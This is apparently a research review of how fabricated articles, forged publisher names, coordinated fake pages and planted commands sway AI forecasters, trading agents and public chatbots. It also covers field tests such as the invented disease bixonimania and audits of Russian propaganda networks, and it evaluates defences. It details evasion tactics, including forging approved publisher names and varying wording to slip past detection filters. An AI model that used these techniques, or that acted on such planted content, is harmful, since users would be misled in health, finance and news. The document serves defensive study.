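A reserved marker can show that text came from a search tool, but not who published the page. Three studies put fabricated news or web pages where an adviser would read them, then recorded its forecast, trade or recommendation. A fourth, *One Fabrication Is Enough*, compared fakes that researchers gave the adviser with fakes it had to find itself.

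### From search to answer

Lu and Zhang built their forecaster in a common way:

1. A model reads the question and writes five search queries.
2. A search program returns the 20 closest matches from the past 60 days of a news archive.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the program keeps up to ten that score at least 4.
4. The model condenses each article into a few bullet points.
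5. The model makes five forecasts from the bullet points, and the program reports the median.

A forged publisher name enters the archive when a crawler copies a page along with whatever publisher the page lists. Software can then use the name to exclude articles, or the model can read it and trust the article more.

The same articles raised forecasts by 21.5 percentage points under the names of major wire services and by 21.2 points under obscure ones. Lu and Zhang conclude that the model ignores publishers, but the model that made the forecasts may never have seen the names. The prompts they print have no separate field for the publisher, and the last step works from bullet-point summaries, which may have left the names out.

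### How far planted news moved forecasts

The test used 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and an archive of 17.4 million real articles. For each question, a small model wrote news stories that supported the attacker's preferred answer. Lu and Zhang counted how many of the forecasts that had favored the opposite answer crossed 50% to the attacker's side. When the attacker wanted "yes", one planted article flipped 56% of these forecasts, three flipped 70%, five 74% and ten 89%.

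Some of these flips had other causes. Running the forecaster again with no planted articles flipped 12% of forecasts, and adding five invented articles that gave both sides flipped 30% towards "yes". That leaves about 44 points for the slant of the five one-sided articles. The slant's effect may have been larger, because the two-sided articles weren't always neutral. One about Tether describes fictitious subpoenas and a fictitious reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion.

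The forecaster was also poor before any attack. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.250, the same as always answering 50%. Always answering 15%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.127. But better models are not necessarily harder to mislead. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, researchers put one fabricated article at the top of the evidence for five much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Between 75% and 97% of the stock forecasts that had disagreed with the article changed to agree with it.

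The Tether question from the start of this report illustrates each step. One of the fabricated articles, labelled as coming from Reuters, announces that Tether has filed for bankruptcy. It quotes "Jane Doe, a leading financial analyst at XYZ Investment Bank", a placeholder that should have raised suspicion. All five fakes passed the relevance check. In its reasoning, the model cited them as recent confirmed developments, set aside how rarely such events happen, and raised its forecast from 0.15 to 0.95.

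That is a 108-fold rise in the odds. Five independent reports would justify it if each were about 2.5 times as likely to appear when Tether was failing as when it was not. Genuine reports of a bankruptcy filing would be far stronger evidence, so the forecast would have been reasonable if the articles had been real. But one forger wrote all five, and no step in the pipeline checked their source.

The relevance check gave the fake articles an average score of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for real articles, because the attacker had written them for the question. Lu and Zhang also tried a stricter forecaster that kept at most five articles and was told to treat single-source reports sceptically. It made better forecasts than the original when nobody attacked it, but five planted articles flipped 77% of its forecasts. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were fake, compared with 4.1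 of ten for the original.

Average accuracy can hide the influence of a fabricated article. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, stock forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the article and 52% with it. But the effect depended on whether the article pointed the right way. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way.

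### An approved list and a forged name

Lu and Zhang tested three defences on their original forecaster, with these results when the attacker wanted "yes":

| Defence | Planted articles | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five | 74% |
| Approved publishers only | Five from obscure outlets | 14% |
| Approved publishers only | Five under approved publishers' names | 77% |
| Separate forecast from each article | One | 18% |
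| Separate forecast from each article | Five | 52% |
| Filter for predictable text | Five with more varied wording | 67% |

The approved list contained the archive's 2,000 most frequent publishers, out of about 10,600. It fully blocked attacks that used obscure outlets, since 14% is about the rate at which forecasts flip by chance under this defence. It also left accuracy on clean news unchanged. The list gave no protection once the attacker used approved names, since the difference between 77% and 74% is too small to be meaningful.

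The forged name worked in this test by getting past the filter, not by influencing the model. The filter read the publisher's name from a field that the attacker had filled in. A system that took the publisher from the web address it had visited would be harder to attack, because the attacker would need control of a listed site. However, some listed sites accept paid announcements. *One Fabrication Is Enough* cites a fake 2021 press release, distributed through GlobeNewswire, that announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

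The second defence makes one forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and takes the median. A single fake can't move the median far, but five fakes among about seven forecasts form a majority. The third removes articles whose wording is unusually predictable to a language model, which is typical of machine-written text. Lu and Zhang set this filter to remove 5% of real articles, and it caught every ordinary fake. When they made the writing model sample words more randomly, the filter caught only 31% of the fakes.

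### False news for a trading agent

Wang and Saxena ran about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent, built on GPT-4o mini, read price data and a news feed and replied with an order to buy, sell or hold. The main comparison covered 3,750 decisions with false or slanted information in the feed and 3,000 with planted commands, such as an instruction to ignore the trading policy. These are the shares of decisions that changed:

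| What the attacker planted | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false event, such as a chief executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| A panel of invented price indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that opinion has turned | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| All planted commands | 13.8% |

A quarter of the commands tried to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have. Without them, the rate for commands is 16.2%.

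The distinction between information and commands is not perfectly clean, because one of the slanted messages includes the instruction to "consider the following evidence only". The false events contain no such instruction, and they had the largest effect. Wang and Saxena did not run a control with harmless added news, so some changes may come from adding any text at all. The planted commands partly fill this gap, since they were also extra text and rarely changed an order.

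Success also depended on the agent's planned decision. Invented indicators changed 91% of planned holds and 12% of planned buys, because the real indicators already supported buying. False events changed 69% of planned holds and 100% of planned buys. Success rates ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, varying more between stocks than between the five kinds of false information.

More capable models resisted some of the fakes. On five stocks, Wang and Saxena replayed the two strongest false events and one example each of three other kinds. GPT-4o never changed its order after the invented indicators or the agreeing sources, but it did after 93% of the false events. GPT-5 changed its order after 43% of the false events, 60% of the invented indicators and 40% of the agreeing sources. Testers can't turn down GPT-5's randomness, so some of its changes may be ordinary variation.

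### Credibility markers and false alarms

One of the two strongest false events was the arrest of a chief executive. When Wang and Saxena removed either its source or its urgent wording, such as "BREAKING", the success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than to the claim. But they tried each wording only five times, on a single stock. One of the "sources" they removed was a trading halt, which is itself news relevant to a trader.

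Even if the agent relies on these signs, a filter that blocked articles with them would also block genuine breaking news. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter that reads only the text can distinguish a real report of an arrest from an invented one, because the wording doesn't show whether the arrest took place.

That argument holds for a perfect imitation, but many fakes are imperfect. Lu and Zhang's filter for predictable text caught every fake until the attacker changed how the model wrote. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, models that read passages one at a time wrongly flagged many genuine ones. When the researchers told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. The text therefore contained useful clues, but the models had no reliable threshold for calling a passage fake, and in ordinary use nobody can tell them how many fakes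 to expect.

Wang and Saxena want defences compared at the same false-alarm rate, but so far they have only two reference points and have not tested a news filter. Without a defence, attacks change 61.7% of decisions and no real news is lost. With a team of AI agents, in which three analysts report to a fourth agent that compares their views and advises the trader, attacks change 9.5% of decisions, and Wang and Saxena put the false-alarm rate at about zero.

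That zero comes from eight ordinary decisions, only one of which was a trade. None tested whether the team would act on genuine breaking news, so the team might ignore a real arrest as readily as a false one. Wang and Saxena's standard for future filters is also inconsistent. They would count a filter as better than the team if it halved the 61.7% success rate while blocking up to 5% of real news. That would leave a success rate of about 31%, three times the team's, and the filter could also block more real news.

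### Pages written for search agents

Chen and colleagues asked 13 models to answer 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. One question was about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and the planted pages promoted an invented product called GlucoBalance Pro. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the pages after reading real search results on the same subject. It kept the background facts accurate and made false claims only about what the pages promoted. People then edited the pages to remove repeated phrases, reused names and accidental matches with real brands. The planted pages took either the first place or the first three places in the search results.

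These are the shares of cases in which the agent endorsed the target:

| Manipulation | Average across models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in the page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False claim hidden in the page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim only in the search preview | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page with an invented authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three unconnected pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
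| An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

As in the trading study, false evidence worked better than commands. Gemini 3 Flash, the most easily misled model overall, endorsed the target in 18.2% of cases when the hidden text was a factual claim and in 2.3% when it was a command hidden in the same place.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a target, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, but apparently for different reasons. Claude often pointed out that pages might be coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on knowledge from training. That would make it vulnerable on unfamiliar subjects, and it did recommend the fake OpenClaw add-on every time. Within the Gemini family, the top model, Pro, endorsed fewer targets (21.2%) than the two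 Flash models (25.8% and 31.4%), but more than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano (6.4%).

Averaged over all models and manipulations, agents endorsed 5% of the targets in finance, 7% in health, 19% in law and 22% in consumer technology. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues phrased the legal questions as requests for advice on what to do, and an answer to those could include a commercial service. Each subject had only 11 questions, and the most vulnerable subject differed from model to model.

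### When several planted sources agree

Chen and colleagues tested whether agreement among sources is persuasive by varying the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages appeared to come from different sources, Gemini endorsed the target in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating one authoritative page two or three times had almost no effect, whereas repeated tables swayed the smaller models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Gemini seems to have discounted obvious copies but not pages that only looked independent.

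In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, planting more fake articles helped mainly by making a forecaster more likely to find one. The researchers added the fakes to a news archive and let a simple forecaster search it. The forecaster read at least one fake in 25% of runs, whether the archive contained one or four that told the story from the same angle. Four that told the same story from different angles, such as company earnings and the wider economy, raised this to 59%. But when the researchers gave the forecaster the fakes directly, three articles reversed 76% of confident opposing forecasts, the same share as one article.

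The kind of claim may explain why the two studies differ. A single report of a $2.5 billion fine is enough to change a stock forecast, while an unknown supplement needs someone to vouch for it. Neither study tested this explanation.

A system of several agents can also create false agreement by itself. Wang and Saxena had three AI analysts read the same feed, debate it for two rounds and pass the record of their debate to a trader. False information changed 74% of the trader's decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent. The analysts had repeated one planted story to each other until it looked like a consensus. When the analysts instead reported to an agent that compared their views, the rate was 9%.

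A forger can fool an agent that has been told to look for agreement between sources by planting several that agree. Chen and colleagues gave three models a warning that included an instruction to find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. On Gemini 3 Flash, the warning reduced endorsements from 73% to 55% when three unconnected pages agreed, but didn't help when the pages cited each other (66% without the warning and 68% with it). It helped the other two models in both cases. When the models ran inside OpenClaw's standard agent software, endorsements of a single invented authority rose from 27% to 59% for Gemini 3 Flash and fell for the other two.

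### How realistic the tests are

Chen and colleagues guaranteed that the agent's first search would return a planted page, and Wang and Saxena put their false news directly into the agent's feed. Both choices raise the success rate, because a real forger also has to get the agent to find the page. Lu and Zhang's forecaster had to search for the articles and retrieved 84% of them, but they assumed that a crawler had already collected everything the forger wrote.

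*One Fabrication Is Enough* measured how much this matters. Its researchers rebuilt two commercial forecasting systems from public descriptions and compared them with a forecaster that searches once. The table shows how often stock forecasts that opposed the fabricated article switched to its side:

| System | Switched when given the article | Found the article by searching | Switched after its own search |
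|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Grok system | 93% | 90% | 41% |

All three systems looked more vulnerable when they were guaranteed to receive the article. Even the single-search system's 33% is mostly chance, since about 20% of its opposing forecasts switched when it hadn't read the article. The two larger systems run eight or ten forecasters, and the article counts as found in the table if any of them retrieved it. The Grok system could therefore find it in 90% of runs and still switch far less often than when every forecaster received it. The archive held only a few thousand passages, so a search of the whole web might find the article less often.

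The instructions and tools also affect the results. Wang and Saxena's trader could not ask its owner or check a story, and it was not told to doubt its feed. These conditions make attacks easier, but most trials marked the planted item as adversarial, which should have made them harder. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could search again, and searches on other subjects returned only real pages, so they had a chance to notice the fraud. A mild warning may do little, however. The forecasters in *One Fabrication Is Enough* were told to weigh possibly unreliable evidence critically, and most still followed the fabricated article.

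The choice of fakes can raise or lower the measured rate. None of the three main studies let the forger learn from failed attempts, so a persistent attacker might do better. *One Fabrication Is Enough* included a stock article only if it had already swayed another model, which raises the measured effect.

None of the simulations included the corrections that follow real hoaxes. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that US shares lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. A denial would come too late for an agent that trades in seconds but could protect one that gives advice the next day. The simulations therefore probably overstate the danger for slower decisions, unless other outlets repeat the hoax before anyone denies it.

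*One Fabrication Is Enough* comes closest to testing a correction, by pairing each fabricated article with another that argued the opposite. Forecasts followed the attacker's article 86% of the time when it appeared alone and 44% when both appeared. But forecasts made with both articles were less cautious than those made without any fakes, with about 31% too small to act on, compared with 68%. Neither article denied the other, so an explicit denial from the company might work better.

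Most of these researchers also avoided impersonating real organisations, either for ethical reasons or to avoid confounding the results. Chen and colleagues allowed only invented institutions, and *One Fabrication Is Enough* used articles from fictional news services. This probably lowers the fakes' success rate, since Khan and colleagues found that larger models have strong preferences among real outlets. Only Lu and Zhang put real publishers' names on their fakes, and they tested small models that may not have seen the names.

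## Field tests on chatbots in public use

In the simulations, researchers had to assume how a forged page would reach an adviser. In a field test, a tester publishes the page on the open web, or picks a false story that is already there, and then questions the chatbots that the public uses. The product's search system, filters and safeguards determine whether the forgery gets through. The tester has less control than in a simulation, because companies change their products often and seldom reveal everything a chatbot read before it answered.

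### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how text travels from the web into language models, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The journal *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026.

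Osmanovic Thunström invented a university because universities rank highly as sources, and a researcher because she thought a person would count for more than a company. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". His employer, Asteria Horizon University, is supposedly in Nova City, California, which does not exist either. The disease's name was also a clue, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, because the ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry.

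The papers also include admissions that they are fake. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reports 92% accuracy in detecting the disease and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. It sorts participants into skin types such as Q to Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI.

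Anyone who read either paper in full would have noticed these admissions. But search systems often give a model only a title and an excerpt, and the first paper's abstract contains none of them. The abstract's only clue to the forgery is that it defines blue light as 500–700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. If the chatbots saw only the abstract, they had much less evidence of forgery than the full paper offered.

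### What the chatbots answered

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light exposure and advised users to see an ophthalmologist. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, said it affected one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might indicate it.

Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Naming the disease helps the forgery succeed, because the question implies that the disease exists and leads a search to the fake pages. When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. These examples show that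 the chatbots could repeat the invention, but they don't measure how often patients would have heard about it.

The dates also make it hard to attribute the chatbots' answers to the fake university. The first preprint went online on 26 April 2024, so any answer from earlier that month must have relied on the blog posts. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 matches the preprint's abstract, but it could also have come from a March blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

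### Into a journal and out again

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. One sentence describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cites the second preprint, whose full title includes the phrase "an RCT with an r-BS design". *Cureus*, which published the article, retracted it on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. In *Retraction* (2026), the editor-in-chief objected to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and wrote that the editorial staff no longer trusted the work's accuracy or provenance. The three dermatologists disagreed with the decision. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, after it had been online for 23 months.

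For 16 months, the invented disease had a genuine credential that an adviser could check, an article by real doctors in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made language models treat the disease as better established. That is plausible, but the article can't explain the first chatbot answers, which came seven months before it.

The answers changed over time. In March 2026, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or fringe, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. When a Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT about it a month after *Nature*'s report, the chatbot did not identify the word as a standard medical term and suggested it might be a typing error, slang or a joke.

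ChatGPT's later answer about the fake disease was much better, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had become better at judging sources. By then, many articles online called the disease a hoax. ChatGPT mentioned none of them, so it may not have searched at all. A tester would also need a real condition for comparison, such as an obscure eye disease.

### False news in bulk

Other field tests use falsehoods already in circulation. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits chatbots by asking about false stories from particular networks. In *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), the stories came from websites that posed as American local newspapers and were run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers, and some cited the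 fake newspapers as authorities.

The next audit covered the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argue that the network writes for web crawlers rather than human readers. They quote Dougan telling Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*). The chatbots repeated false claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave an inconclusive reply in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, Nukta reports.

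An academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Gemini supported it in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, which works out at 14 of the 21.

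The researchers also recorded which answers cited a Pravda site:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five questions taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five questions matching very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

They conclude that the main cause is a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots more generally, its sites should also have appeared in answers to the broad questions.

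### Why the two audits disagree

The reply criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as false as repeating it. The last criticism is hard to assess because NewsGuard's breakdown lists debunked claims separately, and only the scoring rules could show how it distinguished debunking a claim from repeating it.

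The reply also tested four chatbots to NewsGuard's ten, and the other six may have done worse. Its tests ran about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, which gave companies time to block the Pravda sites. Its 416 answers all come from 13 questions, eight of them new.

Differences in scoring explain at most part of the gap. The reply counted any answer that didn't support the false claim as a success, even if the answer was undecided. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, four used it to support the falsehood. About a third of the others presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Those answers would satisfy a forger who wants to create doubt, but they don't count as failures in the 5% figure.

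The two explanations also overlap. A network that publishes millions of articles can reach topics that no reputable outlet covers, and the reply accepts that someone can create a data void on purpose. Flooding the web should work best on those topics, so finding Pravda links only in answers to narrow questions is consistent with either a deliberate campaign or a shortage of good sources. The same finding counts against the stronger claim that the network has changed what chatbots write about well-covered news.

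A later test supports this more reassuring view of well-covered news. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia between December 2025 and July 2026. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the false premise. The AI summaries above search results did worse but still disputed the false claims most of the time.

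NPR also put the same questions to ordinary search engines, a baseline that the earlier audits lacked. Compared with search results, chatbots were less likely to leave a user with an unchallenged falsehood, and AI summaries were more likely to. The comparison is rough, since a list of links can't challenge a claim the way a written answer can, and NPR had to score the two differently. But it is more useful than testing only whether chatbots ever repeat propaganda, because someone who avoids chatbots will usually search the web instead.

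The rise in the debunking rate from 48% in 2025 to about 75% in 2026 may reflect better products or easier questions. The sample is also small. With thirty questions, each counted as an independent observation, a 95% interval around 75% runs from about 57% to 87%. None of these audits reports how the chatbots handled genuine counterparts, such as true but little-known stories.

### Journalists who planted their own pages

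In 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. According to Futurism, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews both repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some of the chatbots' answers included a note that the page might be a joke. After Germain added the words "this is not satire", the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

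Anyone could have typed that sentence without proof, and it may not have caused the change, because chatbots' answers vary between attempts anyway. In the academic audit, Gemini's answers to a repeated question differed in 17% of comparisons, and the other three chatbots' answers differed in 3–4%.

Germain had picked a subject with no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for it, so one page could dominate. He did the same with a list of traffic police supposedly good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the topic during their conversation, Google's summary described two of the invented officers.

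Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to replace Germain as champion by publishing an article that placed her first after a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named him. Germain thinks this was because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, a correction can make a falsehood easier to find, though a single failure could have many causes.

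Commercial versions are more worrying. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product or service of some kind, cited a blog post where a company had ranked itself first in about 44% of cases. He also found that answers about a medical product relied on a fake study the company had put online. With a search engine, users would have seen whose website they were on and could have suspected bias. A chatbot's summary can leave out the source or put it behind a link that few people open.

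### What the credential contributed

Germain published his page on his own website under his own name, with no forged credential, and only the contest and the ranking were false. The bixonimania papers had an invented university, an invented doctor and pages of academic prose. Chatbots repeated false claims from both, which suggests that a forger may not need a credential when nothing else exists on a topic. Chatbots may have repeated stories from the fake local newspapers in NewsGuard's first audit because the sites looked like newspapers, or because no other sites had the story. None of these tests compared the same claim with and without the credential, so they can't show that the credential caused the error.

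Field testers often can't tell whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it while answering. Osmanovic Thunström designed her experiment around Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. But chatbots were describing bixonimania within weeks, and developers usually need months to train and release a model, so those first answers more likely came from live search. Chatbots almost certainly found Germain's page that way too. They could have picked up the Pravda stories, some of which had been online much longer, by either route. The route affects how quickly a company can fix the problem, because it can drop a page from its search results in a day, while a claim learned in training may remain until the next model.

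A better field test would publish two invented items with equivalent text, one credited to a university and one to an anonymous blog, and a second pair with the credits reversed. The tester would ask about all four many times, before and after publication, along with equally obscure real items, and would turn web search off for some of the questions where the product allows it. The main obstacle is ethical, because other people may believe the pages, as the three dermatologists did. Hot-dog rankings avoid that problem, but a chatbot that repeats false claims about hot dogs may be less likely to repeat them about medicine.

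## Trials of warnings, training and checking tools

None of the field tests tried to make a chatbot better at judging sources, but other researchers have tried, using prompts, extra training, changes inside the model and checks that the model can buy. Each defence could help the model tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, or it could only make the model distrust all sources.

### Asking models to check the numbers

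Pradhan and Goley gave the model one of three instructions in the workplace conversations where an analyst disagreed with three other sources. The first was a general instruction to think carefully and evaluate every source critically. The second was a statistical instruction to verify that each source's numbers were consistent and flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist of the exact checks needed, such as the width of the confidence interval and the lowest possible p-value. Writing such a checklist requires knowing the flaw in advance, so Pradhan and Goley used it to find the most that prompting could achieve.

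The general instruction had no useful effect. The table shows the source weight of the analyst's figure for the three models in which the checklist clearly reduced the influence of impossible statistics:

| Model | Analyst's statistics | No instruction | Statistical instruction | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Impossible | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Valid | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
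| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Impossible | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Valid | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | Impossible | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 | Valid | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley's conclusion of general scepticism fits Sonnet's response to the statistical instruction, which cut the weights it gave valid and impossible statistics by about the same amount. But the checklist widened the gap between those weights in all six models tested, not only in Opus. In GPT 5.4 the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28, while the weight on valid statistics fell by only 0.04. Opus got most of the benefit from the statistical instruction, which doesn't name a flaw. Its gap grew from 0.01 to 0.20, while the weight on valid statistics fell by 0.05. The published figures have no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

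The checklist raised the weight Qwen3 32B gave to impossible statistics by 0.12 and to valid ones by 0.24. Only the analyst offered statistics, so a list of statistical checks may have drawn the model's attention to the analyst's message.

### Changing an answer only for a reason

*Correction or Manipulation?* tested two new prompts by replaying its disputes between users and three of the models it studied. One prompt added a sentence warning the model not to simply agree with the user. The other told the model to treat insistence, claimed expertise or reports of what others think as reasons to recheck an answer but not to change it. If the user gave a specific argument or fact, the model was to rework the problem with it, and if the user gave no reason, the model was to ask for one.

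These are the results when the user claimed expertise:

| Model | Prompt | Gave way to a wrong user | Gave way to a right user | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Standard | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Warning | 78.7% | 96.5% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Rule | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Standard | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Warning | 4.0% | 48.6% | 1.68 |
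| GPT-6 Luna | Rule | 0.7% | 31.9% | 1.86 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Standard | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.84 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Warning | 65.3% | 84.6% | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Rule | 78.0% | 86.7% | 0.33 |

The rule nearly stopped Llama from giving way to wrong users, but also made it reject most valid corrections. With the one-sentence warning, Llama had about the same discernment and still accepted almost all valid corrections, but it gave way to most wrong users. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers less often, whether the user was right or wrong, with no clear change in discernment. Ministral gave way to wrong users more often under the rule than without it.

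Llama lost corrections partly because of how the test worked. The scripted users gave no reasons, even when asked, so a model that followed the rule perfectly could rely only on its own recheck. When a user just asked it to double-check, Llama under the rule corrected 14% of its wrong answers and abandoned 2% of its right ones. When the user claimed expertise, those figures rose to 38% and 11%, so the claim still had some influence. A real expert could have explained the mistake, so a fairer trial would give sound arguments to users who are right and flawed ones to users who are wrong.

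The clearest gain came when users cited textbooks. Under the rule, Llama gave way to 70% of users who were wrong, down from 96%, and still accepted 97% of valid corrections. Discernment was also higher than with the simple warning. But only users who were right cited real books, so the gain may not reflect better judgement of sources.

### Warnings before a model acts

The misinformation warning made Gemini 3.6 Flash more cautious but no more selective. It had milder effects on the other models that Kanaan and colleagues tested. Harmful actions fell from 72% to 52% in Gemma 2 27B and from 75% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B. Both models also carried out fewer genuine tasks, with the rate falling from 99% to 92% in Gemma and from 96% to 78% in Llama. Qwen3 14B still acted on almost everything. An unrelated message of similar length changed the rate of harmful actions by at most 4 percentage points,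 so the content of the warning mattered.

If each action counts as an acceptance, d' fell by 0.3 to 0.4 in the four models other than Qwen. These values are rough because some rates are close to 100%, but there is no sign that the warning made the models more selective about acting. If the two kinds of notice were equally common, the warning would prevent about three harmful actions by Gemma 2 27B for each genuine task lost.

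Kanaan and colleagues also tried prebunking, which psychologists use to build people's resistance to misinformation by showing them examples of misleading claims with rebuttals. It never worked better than the plain warning, even when the examples had the same format as the attacks.

In a separate test, the models only had to rate news-like text. Examples taken from fact-checkers raised Gemma 2 27B's AUC by 0.072, while examples written by language models lowered it by the same amount. The model-written examples came from a process whose stories human annotators had mostly judged true, so Gemma's judgement may have worsened because it was shown accurate text as misinformation.

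### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also found that prompts did not stop repeated tables from outweighing a more trusted source, so they trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether a table appeared once or twice.

The method uses two copies of the model. The first, called the teacher, never changes and sees each pair of conflicting tables once. The second, the student, sees the same pair and also a version with one table repeated. Training adjusts the student to reduce this quantity:

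loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term preserves the model's original preferences between sources, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained the student on 1,500 pairs attributed to newspapers and individuals, then briefly on the first term alone. They tested it on different fictional subjects, with government agencies and social media users as the sources, and added a prompt telling it to consider credibility.

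When a government agency was compared with a repeated table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the agency when nothing was repeated. When the agency was compared with social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

This protects strongly against one kind of false corroboration, but the method cannot check whether a government agency really wrote the table. By design, it preserves the original model's response to the agency's name, even when a forger typed it. The tests also used exact copies, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the training would work on more realistic collections of documents.

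### Training on false notices

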